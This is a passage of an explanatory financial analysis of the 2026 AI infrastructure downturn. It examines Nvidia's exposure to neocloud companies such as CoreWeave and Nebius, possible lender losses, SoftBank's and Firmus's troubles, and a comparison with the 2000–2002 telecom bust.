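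Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that "our risk is limited", according to Fortune (2026). That is fair for the neocloud investments alone, but less convincing for a general slump, when Nvidia's shareholdings would lose value, its guarantees would fall due and its sales would drop, all at once.

### If neoclouds ordered fewer chips

Lost sales would hurt Nvidia more than failed investments would. Customers other than hyperscalers, including neoclouds and industrial companies, bought $47.5 billion of its data center products in the three months to October. That was 41 percent of Nvidia's revenue and almost three times what they bought a year earlier.

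The largest neoclouds account for a modest part of this. CoreWeave's capital expenditure from July to September equaled an eighth of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and some of it paid for things other than Nvidia's chips. Suppose CoreWeave planned to spend $38 billion in 2027 and Nebius $42.5 billion, and both then halved their plans. If three quarters of the canceled spending would have gone to Nvidia, Nvidia would lose about $30 billion in sales, or 6.5 percent of its current annual rate. That would disappoint investors, but it is far too little to explain a 36 percent fall in chip stocks.

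Other customers might also take the unwanted chips. Huang told neocloud executives in October, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!", according to people the Wall Street Journal interviewed. But *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes the Journal's report, adds that Huang had told his own finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other companies' chips, leaving Nvidia with more chip wafers and memory than it needed.

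Nvidia has to pay for those supplies whether or not neoclouds order the finished chips. Its purchase commitments grew from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* lists $175 billion of the July total under its 2028 and 2029 financial years. A fall in neocloud orders could therefore cut Nvidia's profit by a larger percentage than its sales, at least until it found other buyers or renegotiated with its suppliers.

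Nvidia's sales had not fallen by late October. Quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, up 20 percent from the previous quarter, and the company forecast about $130 billion for the next one. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so the forecast implies that weekly sales will grow by only about 4 percent. Customers also order months in advance, so the autumn's financing trouble may not show up in Nvidia's accounts until 2027.

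### When Nvidia pulls back

In November, trouble at Nvidia affected the neoclouds more than the reverse. Huang resigned on 12 November for reasons unrelated to neocloud finance, and CoreWeave's shares fell about 9 percent after rising 25 percent the day before. Neocloud shares rose sharply when he returned on 23 November. Nolan reports that several investors and partners had feared that Kress, as interim chief executive, would make fewer deals. Neoclouds whose customers lacked investment-grade credit ratings were most at risk, because they might not be able to finance GPUs without Nvidia's support.

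But Nvidia had begun to pull back while Huang was still in charge. It announced its financing program in July, and within about a month he and Kress were questioning the return on some of the deals. By the end of August the company had paused several deals in progress. In October Huang told neoclouds to get their own customers to pay up front. His return is therefore less reassuring than the rally suggested.

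The pause came shortly before the neoclouds' bonds and shares began to slide, so it may have contributed. Most shareholders could not have reacted to it in October because the Journal did not report it until 15 November, but lenders working on the paused deals would have known earlier.

### What lenders could lose

CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Applied Digital together owed about $76 billion in their latest accounts. If all four defaulted and their lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the lenders would lose about $46 billion. This is very pessimistic, because lenders with a claim on Microsoft's or Meta's payments should recover much more. Even so, the loss would be small compared with the banking system's resources. JPMorgan Chase alone has more than $300 billion of shareholders' equity, which absorbs a bank's losses. The neoclouds' debt is also spread across many banks, bond funds and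 private lenders.

A single lender could still be in trouble if it had lent too much to the sector, and outsiders can't rule this out because the neoclouds' accounts don't show who holds all of their debt. Lenders to the neoclouds' landlords are also exposed. CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more but rents out its computing for shorter periods, so some investors compare it with WeWork, the office company that leased buildings for years and rented out desks by the month. CoreWeave rejects the comparison, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). It has more evidence of future income than WeWork had, because its customers sign contracts for several years, but its leases still run longer than those contracts.

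The cost of new borrowing is a more plausible route for contagion than losses on old loans. Parekh reports that companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary a lot, and a few very large sales can inflate one month. But the drop came before CoreWeave's October sell-off, so the sell-off can't have caused it. Lenders seem to have become more cautious about AI construction in general, and CoreWeave, which has to borrow constantly, then suffered more than most.

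Higher premiums would do little damage to the strongest companies. The premium on CoreWeave's Meta-backed loans has risen by 0.75 percentage points since March. The same increase on the notes Alphabet sold from July to September would have added about $215 million a year to its interest, less than 1 percent of its profit for that quarter alone. Dan Niles, though pessimistic about neoclouds, told BNN Bloomberg that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have established businesses that could cushion them.

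Investors made the same distinction at first. On 8 October, when CoreWeave was down 7 percent, Moadel recorded that a fund of cloud computing companies was down only 0.9 percent and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was down 1 percent. By the end of the month, though, investors were selling software stocks too.

### Firmus and SoftBank

Young companies that needed outside money had a harder time. Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia, planned to raise $5 billion in what would have been the country's second-largest initial public offering. It shelved the plan on 9 October after lukewarm demand and said it would look for private money instead (Murdoch and Chen, 2026, *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*).

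The price was part of the problem. Firmus sought a valuation of $30.6 billion, almost three times its valuation in early August, when it had only two data centers in operation. An offering at that price might have failed even in a calm market. But Firmus withdrew several days before the worst of CoreWeave's bond sell-off, which suggests, like the September drop in debt sales, that investors were already becoming choosier about the whole sector.

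SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put large sums into OpenAI, has much more at stake. It owns most of SB Energy, a developer that had not completed any data centers by October. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, writes that SB Energy needs $174 billion of capital to fulfill contracts worth $430 billion in revenue, most of it from OpenAI. SB Energy's plan to go public at a valuation of $50 billion was on hold.

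Niles thinks SoftBank is already showing signs of trouble. It took a $3.7 billion write-down on power generation equipment, meaning it lowered the equipment's value in its accounts. Niles argues that SoftBank could have sold the equipment if demand were really strong (Scott, 2026, *SoftBank's $3.7 Billion Write-Down Signals Deeper Pain Ahead For Neocloud Sector*). The argument is reasonable, since data centers are short of electricity. But SoftBank may have overpaid or bought equipment that suited few other sites, and the write-down equals only about 2 percent of what SB Energy still has to raise.

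The greater danger is that so many companies depend on OpenAI. OpenAI has leased a campus in Ohio from SB Energy, and Nvidia has agreed to support the project with up to $105 billion of credit, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Gioino mentions earlier talks about $250 billion, and the Journal reported that Nvidia reduced its commitment in August after Kress became skeptical. Even $105 billion is almost three times the $36 billion of support for cloud companies that Dina found in Nvidia's filings. If OpenAI could not pay, SB Energy, SoftBank, CoreWeave and Nvidia would all lose money, though investors might see the trouble first in CoreWeave's shares.

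### How fear spreads

Investors can also sell healthy companies out of fear, however small anyone's actual exposure is. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data company PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that CoreWeave was "a bellwether for the riskier cusp of hyperscaler sentiment".

In November two investment firms were seeking to launch ETFs that would let ordinary investors bet on fears of default at AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *AI Debt Blowups Become Fodder for ETFs Aimed at Retail Investors* (2026). Like the earlier boom in narrow AI funds, the plans are better evidence of what interested investors than of financial stress. If the funds opened and bought default insurance, they could push up its price, and other investors would take the increase as a sign of danger.

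Fear probably explains more of the broad falls in November than direct losses do. CoreWeave and Nebius together lost about $56 billion of market value in the month to 6 November. News unrelated to neoclouds' debts cut Nvidia's market value by about $450 billion, eight times as much, in the few days before Huang resigned.

### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and the companies that made their equipment lent them money to buy it. By 2000, Lucent, a large American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. One of those customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused it more money. When borrowers like Winstar failed, equipment makers lost both the money they had lent and future orders. Lucent's revenue fell from about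 $21 billion in its 2001 financial year to about $12 billion in the next.

Like Lucent, Nvidia supports customers who need steady outside funding. Its $170 billion of credit support is about 37 percent of its current annual sales, a larger share than Lucent's. The AI boom is also bigger. According to Parekh's figures, peak investment is 3.6 percent of US economic output for AI, compared with 1.1 percent for the internet and telecom boom.

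The biggest difference between Nvidia and Lucent is how much they earn. Lucent's profit in 2000 was little more than $1 billion, so its promises to customers equaled several years of profit. Nvidia could cover all of its credit support with about eight months' profit at the current rate. Doing so would mean a very bad year for shareholders, but the company would survive.

Customers are also using what the neoclouds build. After 2000, much of the new fiber-optic cable lay unused for years because telecom companies had built far more than anyone needed. In November 2026, by contrast, GPU rents were rising, and some customers were paying neoclouds before the machines arrived. Many of the neoclouds' largest contracts are with Microsoft and Meta, which are much stronger than the telecom companies that failed.

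Niles doubts that advance payments offer much protection. He points out that after the pandemic, customers who feared a chip shortage signed long-term supply agreements with Microchip Technology, then refused to honor them once they no longer needed the chips. Microchip's revenue was down more than 40 percent year over year for four straight quarters. The comparison applies to payments that customers have only promised, including much of the $9 billion that CoreWeave expected over the winter. Cash that a neocloud has already received is much safer, because a customer who leaves would have to get it back.

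An AI bust could be worse than the fiber-optic bust in one respect, because GPUs lose most of their value within several years, while fiber-optic cable lasts for decades. The companies that bought cable cheaply after the bust could still use it when demand caught up. If demand for AI computing arrived five years late, many of today's chips would be nearly worthless, and lenders who had waited would recover little. The power connections and buildings would keep their value for longer.

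### Cause or warning sign

Neoclouds were an early warning in the autumn. CoreWeave's bonds began falling in September, before the Nasdaq-100's record in October. CoreWeave's shares had also dropped sharply in February, shortly before the index's March correction.

The early fall in neocloud shares does not mean that neoclouds caused what followed. CoreWeave's debt magnifies its share price moves, so its shares react strongly to bad news about AI in general. Neocloud shares also fall too often to be a precise signal. The Nasdaq-100 kept rising for seven weeks after Nebius's plunge on 19 August.

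Several of the shocks to the wider AI market came from outside the neoclouds: Alphabet's spending, the elections, Huang's resignation and OpenAI's revenue. The neoclouds' recovery also did not protect other AI shares. Lenders had grown calmer about CoreWeave by 3 December, but AI shares fell heavily the next day on the news about OpenAI.

The evidence that neoclouds helped cause the falls in other AI stocks is strongest for companies that also depend on outside funding. The high yields on CoreWeave's debt give lenders a reason to charge other indebted builders higher interest, and a neocloud's failure would make it harder for any of them to raise money. Nvidia's and the hyperscalers' known exposures to neoclouds are too small to explain falls as large as those in November.

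Berman's forecast could still prove right, because CoreWeave's lenders are waiting for much of the same news as investors in other AI companies. If OpenAI's revenue recovers and hyperscalers report strong demand in early 2027, both neocloud bonds and AI shares should rise. But CoreWeave or IREN might have to sell large numbers of new shares at low prices, which would keep their existing shareholders from recovering their losses even as shares in Microsoft and other profitable companies recovered.
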